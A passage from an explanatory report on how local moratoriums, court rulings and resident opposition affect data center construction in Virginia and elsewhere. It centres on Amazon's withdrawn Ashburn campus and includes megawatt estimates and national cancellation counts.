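Chesapeake, a city in southeastern Virginia, still decided in July 2026 to put off reviewing data center applications for eight months while it amended its comprehensive plan. Like Loudoun, it set an end date and tied the delay to new rules. Nearby Suffolk also stopped taking new applications during a review, and rural Fluvanna County had adopted a moratorium in September 2025.

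The town of Front Royal, west of Loudoun, adopted a data center moratorium in June 2026, according to Venable. By late July it was drafting a ban on data centers in all its zoning districts, States Newsroom reported. A permanent ban may be easier to defend than a moratorium, because the legislature has clearly given localities the power to decide which uses each district allows. But the ban would leave vested rights in place, and a landowner could argue that excluding an entire industry from the town was unreasonable.

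Stafford County, south of Prince William, decided that it could not pause pending applications. In June 2026 it had approved five data center projects and was still reviewing 11. Its planning director, Michael Zuraf, told supervisors that stopping the reviews midway would not be legally viable, according to Potomac Local News (2026). But even without a moratorium, Stafford had received no new applications since September 2025, when it adopted stricter rules. Some developers had probably hurried to file before the rules changed, which would explain part of the drop.

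## How far local opposition limits new computing capacity

When Amazon withdrew, it gave up roughly as much new data center capacity as it was building every two weeks in 2025. Opponents elsewhere have stopped much larger projects. The country's resulting loss of computing capacity is harder to estimate, because companies can build in another county and would never have finished some of the projects they announced.

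### How much power the four buildings would have used

The industry usually measures a data center's capacity by how much electricity it can draw, in megawatts, because that limits how many servers it can run. Neither Amazon nor the county appears to have published a megawatt figure for the campus. Oladimeji described the July filing in some detail but gave only the floor space.

That is enough for a rough estimate. JoJack puts the four buildings at a little over 800,000 square feet. If a recent cloud data center draws 150 to 250 watts per square foot, the range is:

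- **Low:** 800,000 square feet × 150 watts = 120 megawatts
- **High:** 800,000 square feet × 250 watts = 200 megawatts

The power density is an assumption, and other figures give quite different results. In 2023 GlobeSt reported plans for 18 million square feet and 1,000 megawatts at the Prince William Digital Gateway, the data center complex that QTS and Compass wanted to build beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. At that density, about 56 watts per square foot, the Ashburn buildings would use 44 megawatts. But companies have been requesting 60 to 90 megawatts per data center building in Northern Virginia, which would put the Ashburn total at 240 to 360 megawatts. The Digital Gateway figure is probably too low for buildings that would have opened in the 2030s, while the requests may overstate use because companies often reserve more power than they need. A range of 120 to 200 megawatts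 therefore seems reasonable, though the true number could easily lie outside it. If Roth's figure of 400,000 square feet were the floor space and not the footprint, the range would be 60 to 100 megawatts.

Amazon has much bigger projects in Virginia. It applied for permits for a campus beside Interstate 95, south of Fredericksburg, where it planned at least 770 megawatts of capacity by 2027, according to Construction Owners. The Ashburn buildings would have had between a sixth and a quarter of that much.

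### How the loss compares with Amazon's other construction

Amazon says its cloud business added 3,900 megawatts of power capacity in 2025. The Ashburn buildings would have equaled 3 to 5 percent of that, or 11 to 19 days of additions at that pace. Even at 360 megawatts, they would have equaled about five weeks of additions.

This comparison probably overstates the loss, because the buildings might not have opened until 2033 and Amazon is adding capacity quickly. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July 2026 that the cloud business was on pace to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027.

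The sums involved are also small for Amazon. It expects to make $220 billion in capital investments in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Most of that is for AI data centers, though it also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. At $220 billion a year, Amazon spends the price of the Ashburn campus in about 17 hours. Developers often budget $10 million to $15 million per megawatt for a data center without its servers, so the four buildings might have cost another $1.2 billion to $3 billion, or around 1 percent of Amazon's capital spending for the year.

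The cancelled data centers would have been a larger part of Amazon's plans for Virginia. Hong notes that Amazon announced in 2023 that it would invest $35 billion in data centers across the state by 2040. The land and buildings in Ashburn would have used about 5 to 10 percent of that. But the plan is now a poor guide to what Amazon will build, because the company is spending more than six times the $35 billion in 2026 alone.

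Amazon still has a reason to replace the lost capacity. It says it has "capacity constraints that yield unserved demand", so it could presumably have sold all the capacity the four buildings provided. On 29 October, little more than a week after the withdrawal, Jassy told investors that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. He kept the $220 billion forecast. Losing one campus would hardly have changed it, particularly since Amazon could not have started building there for years.

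### Whether the buildings were meant for AI

No published detail of the plan supports the Tom's Hardware headline that calls the Ashburn buildings "AI data centers". Oladimeji's account of the filing does not mention AI, and The Real Deal's *Amazon pays $427M for university’s Northern VA campus* (2026) describes the planned use only as a "data or information technology center".

AI is a reasonable guess for what the data centers would have been used for. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that purchases of property and equipment had risen by $94.8 billion over twelve months, mainly because of AI. But the same building can hold ordinary cloud servers, AI chips or both, and Amazon would not have needed to choose the equipment until shortly before opening. Ashburn's main advantage is its closeness to other networks, which is useful for banking, video and other services that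 need quick responses, and for running finished AI models. It matters much less for training new models, which can take weeks wherever the computers are.

### Counts of blocked and canceled projects

The most widely quoted national count of projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed comes from Data Center Watch, part of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. The total for 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reported nearly as much for the first three months of 2026. Over the same period, the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, Fortune (2026) reported. The second-quarter total was lower, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

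Heatmap Pro, a research service, counts only projects that developers canceled after local opposition. It found two in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). By February 2026, Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) had identified four more cancellations that year and another four projects that were unlikely to go ahead. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) has the newest total, for the third quarter of 2026.

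| Period | Source | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro, in Gizmodo | Canceled | At least 25 projects, 4.7 gigawatts |
| 2025 | Data Center Watch, in The Online Citizen | Blocked or delayed | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
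| July–September 2026 | McLaren | Halted | About $64 billion |

If no project is counted in both quarters, Data Center Watch's total for the first half of 2026 is $198 billion, already more than for all of 2025. It described the first quarter as a "structural shift rather than a cyclical spike", but the total fell by almost half in the second quarter, which makes the first look more like a spike. The second-quarter total of $68 billion was still well above the 2025 average of $39 billion a quarter, so the amount has clearly increased. The third-quarter figure may use a different definition, and its small difference from the second-quarter figure is not good evidence of a trend.

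The dollar totals are a poor measure of lost computing capacity. They rely on developers' announced values, which may cover every phase of a campus over ten or fifteen years and may or may not include the servers. The Ashburn project could be counted as $427 million for the land or as several billion for everything Amazon might eventually have put on it. A project that opens a year late can also add as much to the total as one that never opens.

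Some of the proposals are also duplicates. A developer may apply in several places for a single project and build only where it gets the best terms. If one county refuses, a count may record a loss even though the developer never meant to build at every site. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator, told Azha, in *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development*, that a new state registry could expose this "phantom load" from January 2027. (An S&P Global article reports that the legislature failed to create the registry, but Hester led the work on data center legislation and is more likely to be right.)

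It is also hard to tell why a project failed. A company that lost its financing may let people think neighbors stopped the project, while one that gave in to neighbors may cite business reasons, as Amazon did in Calvert County. Data Center Watch sells detailed versions of its reports, so it has some commercial interest in a broad definition. The increase is still real, since Heatmap Pro's narrower count also quadrupled in 2025.

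Heatmap Pro's figure of 4.7 gigawatts in canceled projects is probably the most useful, because it measures power and leaves out delays. It is more than the 3.9 gigawatts Amazon added worldwide in 2025. The comparison is not quite fair, because Amazon had already installed that capacity, whereas developers might have taken a decade to build the canceled projects in full.

### Courts, moratoriums, state orders and ballots

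Digital Gateway, which would have had more than 20 times the floor space of the Ashburn project, is the largest recent defeat for data centers in Virginia. Prince William County's supervisors voted 5 to 2 in a 14-hour session to change the county's land use plan for it, according to GlobeSt. Judges later voided the rezonings over the faulty hearing advertisements, and both developers had given up by early July 2026. In *Neighbors, preservationists cheer defeat of data center project*, Pope (2026) called the result a major win for neighborhood groups.

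The flaw in the advertisements was unrelated to noise, power or the battlefield, and the county could in principle have advertised new hearings and voted again. A ruling like this ends a project when the developers no longer expect to win a second vote or cannot wait for one. By September, Prince William's supervisors were unanimous in ending by-right approval for data centers, so the developers would have been unlikely to win a second vote.

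In Maryland, Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium in the summer of 2026 while its council writes rules on where and how companies may build. Protests had started over a proposal to turn the closed Landover Mall into a data center. Krystal Oriadha, who chairs the council, told Azha that she wanted a complete ban, but two years was what the members could agree on. Neighboring Montgomery County chose 18 months, a compromise between proposals for six months and two years, according to the Washington Examiner's *DMV counties push for pause on data center construction*. S&P Global (2026) reported that Montgomery's moratorium covers data centers that use at least 25 megawatts and do not yet have building permits. The same article cites a Bipartisan Policy Center report that found 54 local moratoriums nationwide by late July. Loudoun's later pause would add to that number.

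A moratorium is temporary, but it can end a project whose financing, land option or power contract expires before it lifts. A company that already owns its land, as Amazon did in Ashburn, can wait much more easily.

On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that stopped companies from building large data centers for up to a year, which no other state had done, according to S&P Global (2026). Legislatures have been more reluctant. By July, fourteen other states had considered bills to ban or delay construction. Six of those bills had failed, and a governor had vetoed one. In Maine, a statewide ban came within one House vote of passing, according to Data Center Watch. A state order prevents developers from moving a project to another county, but they can still build it in another state.

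Voters can also decide directly, through ballot measures. S&P Global reported in August that some localities would vote on data center projects in the fall of 2026. The national counts run only to the end of September, so they omit any project that voters stopped in November. Unlike the pressure that residents put on Amazon in Ashburn, a ballot measure can overrule officials who would rather have the tax revenue.

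### Whether companies build elsewhere instead

Robert Montejo, a lawyer who represents data center developers, told S&P Global that data centers "will be built" and that broad moratoriums can push projects to places with more predictable rules. If so, a county's moratorium mostly shifts the projects' tax revenue to another county. Montejo's clients would benefit if local officials believed this, though it may still be true.

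Amazon's recent record in Virginia partly supports Montejo. In early October 2026, about two weeks before the Ashburn announcement, Amazon and King George County reached a new agreement on the $6 billion campus that county supervisors had earlier tried to undo. The county now recognizes Amazon's vested rights to develop the old Birchwood power plant site (Scott, 2026, *King George reaches data center campus deal with Amazon*). Amazon has also paid $700 million for land in Bristow, in Prince William County. CoStar reported that, at about the same time, an affiliate of the investor SDC Capital Partners paid $615 million for a site in Leesburg, in Loudoun itself.

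These deals show that companies are still building in the region, but not that any of the projects replaced the Ashburn data centers. Amazon had planned the King George campus long before it bought the university's land, and might have built both. To show that a project had moved, a researcher would have to trace its customers, equipment and power contracts to another site, which none of the published counts seems to do.

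Developers are also finding it harder to move projects to other counties. The third campus that Amazon planned in Louisa County was to have seven substations and 7.2 million square feet, nine times the floor space of the Ashburn project, according to Bisnow's *Amazon Planning 1,370-Acre Virginia Data Center Campus*. Amazon withdrew that plan too after residents objected. Data Center Watch found active opposition groups in 49 states. Leaving one county costs a developer fairly little, but it gains little by moving if residents of the next three counties also object.

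Distance adds little delay for most computing. King George is about 55 miles from Ashburn in a straight line. Light travels about 125 miles through glass fiber in a millisecond, so a round trip takes around one millisecond, or slightly more because cables do not run straight. A person using a website or a chatbot would not notice. The delay matters more for databases that keep identical copies in several buildings, because each change may have to wait until every copy confirms it. Moving to Louisiana, about a thousand miles away, would add at least 16 milliseconds per round trip, which would hinder those databases but be almost irrelevant to training an AI model.

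Distance has other drawbacks, such as the need for new fiber lines and a smaller supply of trained technicians. Amazon paid about four times the campus's assessed value, so it evidently valued a site in Ashburn well above ordinary land. But it can recover part of the price by selling the land for housing, and rural land costs far less. For AI training in particular, cheap land with plenty of power is probably better than an expensive site near the exchanges.

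### Shortages of power and equipment

The effect of a canceled project on total computing capacity also depends on what is in shortest supply. If a company has enough land but too few transformers (devices that change the voltage of electricity), it can send the transformers from a canceled site to another and build about as much as before. If it is short of land with a grid connection, losing such a site reduces how much it can build.

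Many data centers are late for reasons other than local opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the research company Sightline Climate estimated in February 2026 that as many as half of the world's data centers due that year could be late. Axios lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment among the causes, along with community opposition. KSST's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026) reported in April that companies had announced as much as 12 gigawatts of U.S. capacity for completion in 2026 but had broken ground on only about a third of the projects. The headline's mention of cancellations goes further than Sightline's estimate, because a project that misses its date may still open later.

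*US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post by Introl, which installs data center equipment, gives waiting times of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers. That is about two and a half years, whereas Axios gives a typical construction time of 12 to 18 months. Introl has a commercial interest in the subject, but if its figures are roughly right, a developer that has not ordered its transformers faces a longer delay from that wait than from a one-year moratorium.

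The Ashburn campus had land but lacked the electrical infrastructure for data centers, so Amazon did not lose a site that was ready to use. It can install the equipment it would have bought for the campus elsewhere. The net loss of computing capacity is therefore probably well below 120 megawatts and may be close to zero.

Opponents limit capacity more when they stop a project that already has power, or when they block power lines and substations. Refusing one substation can delay several data centers, so Loudoun's recent substation decisions may affect capacity more than the campus dispute.

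### How large the effect could become

Construction has so far kept growing despite opposition. The real estate company CBRE found a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, up about 25 percent in a year, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026). Existing supply in those markets had risen by a third, to 10,903 megawatts. Only 1.4 percent of it was vacant, and customers had leased about 80 percent of the space under construction. These figures mainly cover data centers for lease, so they leave out much of what Amazon builds for itself.

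Construction might have grown faster without local opposition, so these figures do not prove that opposition has had no effect. With so little vacant space, companies would surely have used some of the capacity that opponents blocked. The figures also lag behind the disputes, because most of the buildings under construction in early 2026 were approved before the recent wave of moratoriums. Any shortfall from that wave would appear in 2027 or later.

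Developers canceled 4.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, and at that rate cancellations would total 47 gigawatts over ten years. If developers would never have built half of that anyway, and moved half of the rest elsewhere, a rough estimate of the net loss would be about 12 gigawatts. That is 11 percent of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF, an energy research company, expects American data centers to need by 2035. At twice the 2025 rate, the loss would be more than a fifth of that need. Both fractions are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. But opposition would not have to grow much to become a serious limit, especially if developers found fewer places to move to.

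Opponents can also change how companies build without reducing how much they build. Amazon gave up a groundwater permit in King George and paid for quieter fans at Great Oak. Maryland passed a law in May 2026 that requires data centers to pay for their own energy upgrades. David Lapp, who represents Maryland's household utility customers, told Azha that moratoriums are useful because they give regulators time to write rules that protect those customers.

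If a data center moves elsewhere in the region, the first site's neighbors avoid the noise but still face higher electricity bills. Oriadha made this point about Prince George's County, where residents already pay more because of data centers in Virginia. She wants national rules because, she said, "the grid doesn't know what jurisdiction you're in."
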